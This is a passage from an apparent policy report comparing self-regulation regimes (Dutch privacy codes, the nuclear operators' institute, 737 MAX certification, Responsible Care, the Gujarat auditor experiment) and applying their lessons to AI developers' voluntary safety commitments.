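The best evidence that negotiation builds trust comes from the private investigators. While their code was still a draft, they let officials into their offices to read client files and check whether the code covered the problems in them. The investigators knew that the files would probably reveal breaches of the law. Ulco van de Pol, who negotiated for the authority, said that both sides understood the visit as a test of the code, not an inspection, and that personal trust made it possible.

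Frank discussion also produced better rules. Banks wanted to use customer data to work out who might buy which products, and the authority feared that they would profile each customer. When the two sides explained what mattered most to them, they found that the banks needed to know only what type of customer bought a product, so the code allowed banks to analyse customers in aggregate. In another case, a customer who had sent money to the wrong account needed the recipient's name to get it back. The authority first thought the bank had to ask the recipient's permission, which few recipients would have given, but it agreed to an exception once the banks had explained the problem.

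Richard Wishaw, another former official, thought negotiation was the wrong way to look for misconduct. He said he had learned most by investigating complaints, when he could question staff, read internal memos and see whom a company paid for information. One such investigation found that lawyers and bailiffs, who had special rights to obtain personal data, were illegally passing it to the trade information bureaus in return for information that helped them collect debts. The authority had not discovered this while negotiating a code with the same bureaus.

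The investigators and the bureaus had different incentives. An industry will explain its business in detail if doing so might get it a more workable rule, and it may reveal some breaches in the process. It has no such reason to volunteer a fact that would end a profitable practice. Regulators can therefore use negotiation to find out what rules would cost, but they are unlikely to learn much about serious wrongdoing from it.

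Industries sometimes used their position to obtain weak rules. The law required companies to tell people before collecting data about them, which would have made private investigation impossible, so the authority sensibly allowed investigators to notify people afterwards. But employers who had wrongly suspected an employee often wanted to keep the investigation secret to avoid spoiling the working relationship. At the investigators' request, the authority agreed that the employer could take over the duty to notify the employee, even though the employer had the strongest reason not to do it. Van de Pol admitted that he had always known this was a weak point, and blamed the structure of the negotiations, in which the industry wrote the text and the authority could only react.

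The authority could also refuse to approve a code. It insisted that trade information bureaus get a person's consent before asking a landlord or employer about them, which the bureaus thought would ruin their debt collection business. Talks on renewing their code failed, the old code expired in August 2008, and the authority did not approve a new one until August 2011. In the meantime, the bureaus lost their safe harbour, but the statute still applied to them. Another advantage of a baseline law is therefore that a regulator can reject a bad code without leaving the industry unregulated.

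The codes showed little of the flexibility that the government had hoped for. Industries seldom revised a code during its five-year term, and most codes expired before a replacement was ready. The banks and insurers had no code from January 2008 to April 2010. The Tweede Kamer's *Evaluatie Wet bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2008) records a parliamentary debate in November 2007 in which a member cited researchers who had found the underlying law complicated and inflexible as well. A code that takes four years to negotiate is poorly suited to fast-moving technology, even if its drafters understand the subject well.

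### Whether firms followed the codes

Supporters of negotiated rules expect firms to obey rules more willingly if they helped write them. Dutch industry representatives told Hirsch the same, and trade associations held training sessions on their codes. Drafting a code also forced companies to find out what they were doing with personal data. The banks had to trace how information moved through their back offices, which their lawyers had paid little attention to.

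Few people checked the results. The authority had fewer than 100 employees to oversee the whole economy and could not impose significant fines. Trade associations were eager to discipline disreputable small firms, which one representative called "cowboys", because a scandal could damage everybody. They were much less eager to examine their established members, and most waited for complaints. Since people rarely know which companies hold their data, few complained. The bureaus' association had received six complaints in about seven years. A lawyer for the banking association said "we don't know" when asked whether banks were following their code.

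Only one study looked closely at compliance. After a series of complaints about private investigators, the Ministry of Justice commissioned the research firm Regioplan to evaluate their code, and it reported in October 2007. Investigators followed some rules regularly but broke others most of the time. In more than half of their cases, they failed to use the least intrusive method. The code also required two investigators to conduct and tape each interview, and they broke this rule nearly two-thirds of the time. They were particularly bad at making sure that innocent employees learned of an investigation, a duty the industry had fought to weaken. Regioplan partly blamed the investigators' belief that they were unlikely to be caught.

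The complaints may have singled out an unusually bad industry, and Hirsch gives no figures for the years before the code, so the study does not show whether the code made investigators behave better or worse. The evidence is still damaging because this code had stronger legal backing than most. The association had persuaded the ministry to build the code into the conditions for an investigator's licence, so it also covered firms outside the association. The notice in the Staatscourant (2004), the official gazette, made the code part of the regulations for detective agencies. This dealt with free riding and put a firm's licence at stake, but the severe penalty had little effect on firms that did not expect anyone to check.

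The association responded to the study by requiring members to hire an independent auditor every three years. A firm that passed could display a quality mark, and one that failed would lose its membership. Hirsch saw this as a promising answer to the shortage of public inspectors because the firms paid for the audits, and he recommended that American schemes copy it. But the association itself trained the auditors, and the scheme was too new for him to judge its effect.

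The codes have outlasted the 2000 law. The authority approved its first code under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation in August 2020, but it still had to accredit a separate body to monitor the firms that joined, as Hunton reported at the time. The private investigators have also kept their code, and a new version appeared in the Staatscourant (2022). Every detective agency in the country must follow it, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Privacy code of conduct for detective agencies*.

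### The conflict between trust and openness

The officials won the private investigators' trust in closed talks. Hirsch asked the negotiators whether consumer and privacy groups should take part from the start, as the White House paper proposed, and they firmly said no. Companies had spoken freely because they did not expect anyone to use their words against them. Hustinx compared the talks to a parliament, where all the parties sit in one chamber but make their real deals elsewhere. He thought that if outsiders were always in the room, industry and officials would settle matters by telephone beforehand.

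Closed talks leave the public with little influence. By the time the authority asked for comments on a code, it had often worked on the text for months or years and did not want to reopen it. Few people commented anyway. When the investigators asked to leave notification to the employer, nobody in the talks represented the employees.

The 1989 law had tried to prevent this by requiring each industry to consult representatives of the people whose data it held. Hustinx said that there were too few organised groups for this to work, and parliament dropped the requirement in 2000. Hirsch's list of codes suggests that consultation was sometimes possible. One small privacy foundation helped to prepare eight of the codes approved in the 1990s, including those of the banks, insurers and direct marketers, so involving outsiders did not always prevent agreement. But Hustinx also said that third parties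 never joined the negotiations with the authority, and one foundation is unlikely to have matched the expertise of so many industries.

Lokke Moerel, a Dutch privacy lawyer, suggested splitting the process into two stages. Industry and government would first write a draft in private. Consumer and privacy groups would then join while the text could still change, and the authority would ask for public comments only after that. The groups would have no veto, but they could complain to politicians or the press if they thought the draft one-sided. Industry might also benefit, because the public would have more confidence in a code that critics had examined.

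This proposal would give outsiders much less than the full access and right to sue that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Two stages would probably be enough to catch a lenient clause, since any competent employees' group would have objected to leaving notification to the employer. The two stages would not have exposed the illegal trade in data between bailiffs and bureaus, because no draft code mentioned it. Finding facts that a company wants to hide requires an investigator with legal powers, regardless of who takes part in the process.

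The same conflict affects how well the Dutch model would work in the United States. Hirsch worried that American companies, officials and campaigners were too used to fighting one another in court to solve problems together. But the United States also has many well-funded consumer and privacy groups, which the Netherlands lacked, and they could stop industry from dominating the talks. He thought American codes might work even better than the Dutch ones if the participants could cooperate while still checking one another, but that otherwise the talks would collapse into argument.

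### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise their own standards. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes the transformation in safety that followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. As his title suggests, each company depended on even the worst-run plant to operate safely, because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

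The institute sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. Some of its members work at other companies' plants and know from experience where operators cut corners. They watch the staff at work, examine the equipment and question the managers. The institute then rates the plant on a scale from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the rating, but the heads of all the companies learn the results at a private annual meeting, where a chief executive with a badly rated plant must face colleagues whose businesses it has put at risk. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied the institute in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling, drew attention to this pressure. It also noted the role of the industry's mutual insurer, which considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a company money even if no accident follows.

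James Ellis, who ran the institute from 2005 to 2012, also lists peer pressure among the reasons it works, along with a chief executive from outside the industry and directors willing to criticise their peers. In his account, the institute complements the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission enforces a legal minimum, while the institute pushes for excellence and takes on some of the work, such as accreditation.

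The institute is not independent by the usual test, because the companies it judges pay for it and lend it staff. The inspectors' incentives make up for this, since an accident at one company would also harm their own employers. They therefore have good reason to check carefully, even if they like the people they inspect. This incentive is unusual; a trade association of Dutch banks, for example, had much less to lose if one member kept customer data too long.

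The public regulator matters too. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute spent years pressing the owner to improve, without success. In 1987 the federal commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, which forced out the chairman and president within months. Rees regards this episode as important evidence of how the two bodies depend on each other.

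After Three Mile Island, the commission looked for ways to judge how well companies managed their plants, but it insisted on numerical measures that researchers could not supply, and the industry resisted inspections of its management. In the mid-1980s the commission deferred to the institute on assessing management, according to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). The institute may have been better suited to the job, since its reviewers had run plants themselves, but the arrangement left the commission with less knowledge of its own about a common cause of accidents.

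Confidentiality raises the same problem as the closed talks in the Netherlands. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the commission to release safety reports that the institute had voluntarily given it. The institute argued that plant staff would speak less candidly if the public could read what they said. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could keep the reports secret. Officials can therefore learn from the reports, but people who live near a plant can't read them and have to trust that somebody is acting on them.

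By the industry's own figures, emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. Wolak and Taylor, who compare how nuclear power and finance manage risk, credit the institute with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit for the improvement, because the federal commission also tightened its rules after the accident and operators were gaining experience in the same years.

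Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, pointed to failures such as the one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. He argued that because the institute's standards are higher than the legal minimum, a plant that falls below the minimum must already have fallen below the institute's standards without anyone correcting it. He also cited several other plants that had to shut down for more than a year. These cases show that peer pressure can fail badly even with a regulator behind it, but not how many plants it kept from reaching that point.

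Other industries may find the institute hard to copy. Ellis points out that nuclear operators had a single accident that changed everyone's mind, sold power in separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had few commercial secrets to protect. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. An engineer from one developer who spent two weeks inspecting another would learn commercially valuable secrets.

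### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far stronger legal powers than the Dutch privacy authority. No airliner can carry passengers in the United States without its approval, and it can ground a whole fleet. But it has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it has long allowed qualified people in the industry to do some of the checking on its behalf. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these people individually and they reported to its engineers. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed them itself. By the time of the crashes, the Boeing unit had about 1,500 members, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw it.

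Boeing announced the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software known as MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. The original design worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

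Several official inquiries examined how the aircraft was approved. One, by a panel of aviation regulators from ten countries, found in October 2019 that the FAA had too few specialists overseeing the Boeing unit and a limited understanding of MCAS. With more experienced engineers, the FAA might have asked what would happen if the sensor failed. Delegation tends to create this problem because supervisors gradually lose expertise when others do the detailed work.

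The FAA also lacked information. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in June 2020 that FAA test pilots knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, but that key engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the change. In September 2020 the House transport committee revealed that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing, whose safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, did not tell the FAA about the test.

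Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down the MCAS software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each aircraft if pilots who already flew the older 737 needed simulator training for the new one. A full account of MCAS might have led the FAA to require that training.

Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf were in a difficult position because the company paid them and decided on their careers. In a 2016 internal survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported such pressure (the two groups may overlap). Independence was also a problem within the FAA itself, where the committee found that managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including in a dispute over whether engine debris could cut the MAX's rudder cables.

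In January 2021, after the crashes, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines and the victims' families, and the criminal fine was about $244 million. The grounding cost Boeing far more. Honesty would have been much cheaper, but the people who withheld information in 2016 presumably did not expect two crashes and a federal investigation. To make earlier detection more likely, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say over which company employees may act on the FAA's behalf, and forbids companies to interfere with those employees.

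### The five conditions across the cases

| | Dutch privacy codes | Nuclear operators' institute | 737 MAX certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator expertise | Good on the law, and officials learned about each business from the talks | Mostly in the institute, whose reviewers had run plants | Too few specialists for the work they supervised |
| Mutual trust | Strong in several sectors | Strong among the operators | Strong on the FAA's side, and misplaced |
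| Information flow | Good on the cost of rules, poor on breaches | Good within the industry, closed to the public | Boeing withheld facts about MCAS |
| Independence | The authority was independent, the trade associations were not | Operators paid for it, but each suffered from the others' accidents | Boeing employees judged Boeing's design |
| Credible sanctions | Weak, because firms rarely expected detection | Peer pressure and premiums, with closure behind them | Severe, but only after the crashes |

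Trust was present in all three cases, so it can't explain why they turned out differently. It helped Dutch officials write workable codes and nuclear operators speak openly about their mistakes, but it also made it easier for Boeing to mislead the FAA. Inspection by people with a reason to find faults explains the results better. Nuclear plants had such inspections every two years, whereas Dutch private investigators went largely unchecked until a study exposed them. At Boeing, some of the people responsible for finding faults feared for their careers if they spoke up.

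Three cases are too few to establish this, particularly since writers often choose a case because they already know how it ended. The institute is famous because nuclear safety improved, and the inquiries into the FAA exist because two MAX aircraft crashed. The same delegation system approved many other designs that flew safely. Between February 2009 and the end of 2018, accidents on American passenger airlines killed only one passenger. A study of all the aircraft approved under delegation would give a more favourable picture than one that started with the MAX.

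The Dutch codes are less subject to this bias because Hirsch chose them for their resemblance to the American proposals, not for their results. But his study had no comparison group. He suggested comparing the codes with the rules that regulators in other European countries had written for the same industries. Researchers can also compare firms that join a scheme with similar firms that stay out, as they have done with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme.

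## Statistical studies and a field experiment on voluntary programmes

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1989 because the public had come to distrust all of them. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company suffered for its rivals' accidents, much as nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island.

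The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the programme a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required practices rather than specific results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could in principle satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive. The association, whose approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", said it would expel persistent offenders but expelled none during the 1990s.

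### Which companies joined

Companies can free ride on a programme like this without joining, because non-members share many of the benefits of a trade association's work, such as its lobbying, as Jennifer Nash points out in her survey of industry codes. They can also join and then make no effort. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes the problem to the way a company's failure to self-regulate often harms the whole industry, not just that company.

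Adverse selection concerns who joins. Suppose a clean company and a dirty one pay the same membership fee, and their neighbours can't tell them apart once both display the badge. The dirty company has more complaints and lawsuits to fend off, so the badge is worth more to it. If the association can't keep such companies out, they may join in large numbers, and the public can then learn very little from the badge.

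King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, looked for both problems in public pollution records. American law requires plants that handle more than a certain amount of toxic chemicals to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms. Only 130 of these firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

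A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A plant's total for the year was

E = Σ w × e,

where e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and w is that chemical's weight. They set the weight at one divided by the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. This is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, the main ingredient of rubbing alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would therefore score 10 + 1 = 11.

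They then estimated how much a plant of the same size in the same industry would normally release that year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that figure. This stopped a large plant from looking dirty merely because it was large. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with more weight given to bigger plants.

Large companies, well-known companies and companies that made mostly chemicals were more likely to join. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so they had reason to take part even if others contributed nothing. But firms that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to join, as adverse selection would predict. This pattern dated from the start of the programme, and King and Lenox found no sign that heavy polluters rushed to join later or that cleaner firms left.

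### Whether members improved

Members of Responsible Care and non-members both reduced their pollution, and the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Relative to similar firms, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members after 1990. The gap was 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, so over six years it would add up to about a third of a standard deviation.

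King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Until 1990, the association's members and other firms cut their emissions at similar rates. Afterwards, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members. Lenox later told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the industry as a whole was cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

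The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. This test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, the only ones whose membership changed. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox's statistical models also explained only a small part of the differences in firms' improvement, partly because pollution tends to fall in sudden steps when a plant installs new equipment.

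Another possibility, suggested by King and Lenox, is that the programme drew the attention of campaigners and customers to companies outside it, which then had to clean up. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's effect on the industry as a whole. The result still counts against the claim that shared values, peer pressure and advice make members improve faster without sanctions, since members received all three.

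### Accidents and reputation

Responsible Care looks much better in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, in which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) followed 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. Firms choose whether to join, so a simple comparison might credit the programme with differences that already existed. They therefore estimated its effect using pressure from pollution regulators, which made some firms more likely to join but, they argued, did not affect accidents directly. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

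A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. The estimate depends heavily on how researchers account for members' choice to join. If regulatory pressure also made managers more careful in general, the larger figure would overstate the programme's effect. Even with the smaller estimate, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the avoided losses at $180 million a year.

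The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense if companies act on advice that benefits them. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its employees, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A code that spreads good safety practice can therefore reduce accidents without enforcement, but it gives a company much less reason to spend money on cutting emissions. AI developers probably have a similar incentive to stop thieves from copying their models, and a weaker one to prevent harm to other people.

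The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. Companies therefore got much of what they had wanted from Responsible Care, though their emissions fell no faster than other firms'. King and Lenox had warned that an association that sets out to protect a reputation can work on public perception instead of the underlying problem.

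### After outside certification

The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, announced a major reform in 2002. King and Lenox's findings contributed directly to the reform, according to an account by King published by the Tuck School of Business. By then, companies could also do most of what Responsible Care required by obeying the law. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

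From 2005, every member had to hire an accredited outside auditor to examine its headquarters and some of its plants. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. These audits appear to supply the independent check that King and Lenox had found missing, but the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether its emissions had reached any particular level.

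Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that, on average, certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) applied the same approach to accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

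Outside checks may still be useful despite these results. The 2013 version of the research also reviews studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that relies on outside auditors. The two studies it describes as most systematic, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others did. Another study found no link between certification and lower emissions. Certification may work when it attracts firms that intend to improve, but do little when an association imposes it on members who joined for other reasons. Certification could also fail because a company with an excellent procedure for setting goals can still choose easy ones.

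The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Members could have claimed large cuts in the 1990s too, but figures like these can't show what the programme achieved because they don't compare members with firms outside it.

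### Dutch environmental covenants

The covenants that the Dutch government began negotiating with polluting industries in the late 1980s were much closer to co-regulation than Responsible Care, which was self-regulation. *Conditions for the success of negotiated agreements* (Bressers and de Bruijn, 2005) describes how the environment ministry and regional governments bargained with each sector over its contribution to often ambitious national goals. Representatives of the same organisations then frequently sat on committees that guided the work.

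*Environmental negotiated agreements in the Netherlands* reports on an official evaluation of the system, which judged covenants by their effectiveness, efficiency, and side effects on learning and flexibility. Effectiveness alone can mislead, because an industry can meet every target if it negotiates easy ones. In *Negotiation-based Policy Instruments and Performance*, Bressers, de Bruijn and colleagues (2011) therefore examined both how ambitious the covenants were and what resulted from them. Features of the policy setting explained much of the variation in both, and one of the most important was the attitude of decision makers in the companies concerned.

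This finding is hard to interpret, although it seems to favour trust and goodwill over threats. Managers may welcome a covenant because they care about pollution, because they trust the officials, because their factories can meet the targets cheaply, or because they expect a harsher law if talks fail. Segerson and Miceli's model would predict that even managers who cared nothing for the environment would welcome a covenant for the last reason. Comparing covenants can't separate these causes unless the study measures each of them well.

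Research in individual industries suggests that economic conditions mattered a good deal. The Institute for Environmental Studies examined voluntary agreements in the Dutch textile, paper and fertiliser industries and concluded that pressure from declining markets had more influence than the aim of responsible care. It credited the agreements with better contacts between business and government, simpler procedures and more openness about companies' environmental performance, but saw only a limited role for them in sustainable development. The Common Sense Initiative in the United States had a similar record.

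Trust that the government will keep its commitments may matter more than personal trust between negotiators. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* compares cases in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and finds that governments implemented negotiated agreements where regulators could credibly commit to the agreements' objectives. Such commitment is harder in political systems that divide power among many bodies and let many groups intervene in policy. A company has little reason to invest in a deal with one agency if another agency, a court or the next administration can undo it. Many leading AI developers are American, so they face this problem with any promise that depends on the US government doing something in return.

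### Promises made to a regulator

The Dutch studies leave open how much a promise depends on public inspection. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied this question using American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an Environmental Protection Agency policy, a company that looks for its own violations, reports them promptly and corrects them can receive a much smaller fine. Plants that used this policy were in effect promising to police themselves, and Short and Toffel examined which of them later complied better with the law.

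Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it, which limits the value of self-policing at the plants where a regulator would most like it to work. An earlier study of 16 chemical plants by Nash and Howard, which King and Lenox cite, similarly found that Responsible Care most influenced firms that already had an environmental programme.

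Short and Toffel also found that plants were more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This can be reconciled with the finding about surveillance. A plant that volunteers is more likely to mean it than one that signs up under threat, which may only want to escape immediate trouble. Regular inspection then helps because a manager who wants to spend money on compliance can point to it, and competitors can't save money by cheating. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to regulators to begin with persuasion and keep strong powers in reserve.

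Plants are not selected at random for inspection or for voluntary programmes, so some of these differences may have other causes. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on firms' sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement that deters. The AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 had only half of the favourable combination. Companies made them without the threat of a specific penalty, but no public inspector routinely monitored the companies or their competitors afterwards.

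### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

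The four economists worked with the regulator to change this for some plants. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly assigned 233 to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the old one. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups were very unlikely to reflect existing differences between the companies. None of the studies of Responsible Care used random assignment.

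| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random allocation |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Who checked the auditor | Usually nobody | A separate team that repeated some measurements without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Under the new system, the repeat measurements, known as back-checks, gave auditors a reason to measure honestly, since a second team might soon visit the same chimney. The researchers also had a team take similar readings at plants under the old system to see how far ordinary audit reports were from the truth.

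Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The independent readings showed that 59% did. False readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors wrote down whatever number would pass. Some auditors may never have taken a measurement, since many plants paid them less than a proper audit would have cost.

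The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The difference remained when the researchers compared reports by the same auditors under the two systems, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain it. Plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator tended to reserve its most severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations.

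The experiment can't separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant in the treatment group received random allocation, central payment, a fixed and generally higher fee, and back-checks all at once. Central payment alone might have been enough, or back-checks might have kept auditors honest even if plants had kept paying them. The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, which allows a comparison over time, but auditors might have improved with experience anyway. A government that copied only the cheapest part could not count on the same result.

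Accurate reports also mattered because they went to a regulator that could act on them. Duflo and her colleagues ran a second experiment with the same regulator, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), that assigned extra inspections to a random group of plants. Those plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but they did not significantly reduce their average emissions. The regulator already used its own judgement to visit the worst polluters, so the extra inspections mostly found lesser violations that it was unlikely to punish severely. More inspections therefore achieve little unless they find violations that lead to serious penalties.

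### What carries over to AI developers

The findings about incentives probably apply best to AI, because AI evaluators chosen by developers have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, and a central fund could pay them too. The weakness of Responsible Care's codes also closely resembles that of AI safety frameworks, since developers set their own thresholds and judge their own results.

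Random allocation of auditors would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke from a chimney, but few organisations can test whether an advanced AI model could help with biological weapons. Developers would also object to giving a randomly chosen outsider access to a valuable unreleased model. A government could still choose at random from a short list of approved evaluators, or have a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

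Such a second team and the first evaluator could both be honest and still reach different results on the same AI model, because one of them is better at getting the model to show what it can do. Pollution inspectors largely avoid this problem. Smoke readings also vary from day to day, but the researchers in Gujarat could average hundreds of them and see that the errors almost all favoured the plant. With only a handful of AI models a year, it may be hard to tell from a discrepancy whether the first evaluator was biased.

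Even pollution researchers disagree about how to measure harm. King and Lenox compared their toxicity weights with those in a newer database under development at the Environmental Protection Agency and found a correlation of only 0.43. But they could check whether different weights changed their conclusion, because all the weights applied to the same reported pounds of chemicals. AI researchers have no comparable agreed unit. A test score measures what a model can do under certain conditions, and estimating the probability of catastrophe from it requires several disputed assumptions about attackers, safeguards and luck.

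Catastrophes are also too rare for statistics to show whether a programme prevents them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's main estimate implies that, without the programme, 100 chemical plants would have had a little over four accidents a year. At that rate, ten AI developers would have about four serious accidents in a decade. A programme that prevented 69% of them would leave one or two, a difference that could easily arise by chance. No realistic period of observation would be long enough to measure a programme's effect on a disaster that might happen once in a century.

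The AI industry is also small, and most of its leading companies signed the commitments at about the same time, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with. King and Lenox could compare members with well over a thousand non-members. If researchers find that AI developers test their models more thoroughly than they did in 2022, they can't easily tell whether the change was caused by the commitments or by customers, competitors and more capable models.

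Researchers can still study behaviour that happens often and leaves a record, such as whether a developer published a promised test result before release, how long it took to fix a reported vulnerability, or how often an outside team confirmed its findings. These measures are closer to the management practices in Responsible Care than to its members' emissions, so good results would not prove that the models were safe. Such studies also need comparable records from every company, which the 2023 and 2024 commitments did not create. King and Lenox could do their research only because the law made all chemical plants above a certain size report their releases, including plants whose owners had promised nothing.

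## Studies of what AI developers published against what they promised

Researchers lack comparable records from every company, so they have judged whether AI developers kept their promises mostly from what the companies chose to publish. They have compared blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks with the original promises, and older versions of the frameworks with newer ones. The results are good evidence of how much an outsider can find out, but weaker evidence of how the companies behaved.

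### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Eight companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company stores the weights securely, limits access to employees who need it for their jobs, and runs a programme to detect insiders who might steal them.

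The researchers counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected each company's main documents and used an AI search tool to look for more. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the team found public documents showing it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

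The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies with no audio or image models got full marks; the eight that had them averaged 84% |
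| Publishing reports on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | Includes very broad promises, such as protecting children |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with government |
| Testing models for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
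| Helping with large social problems | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens to understand AI |
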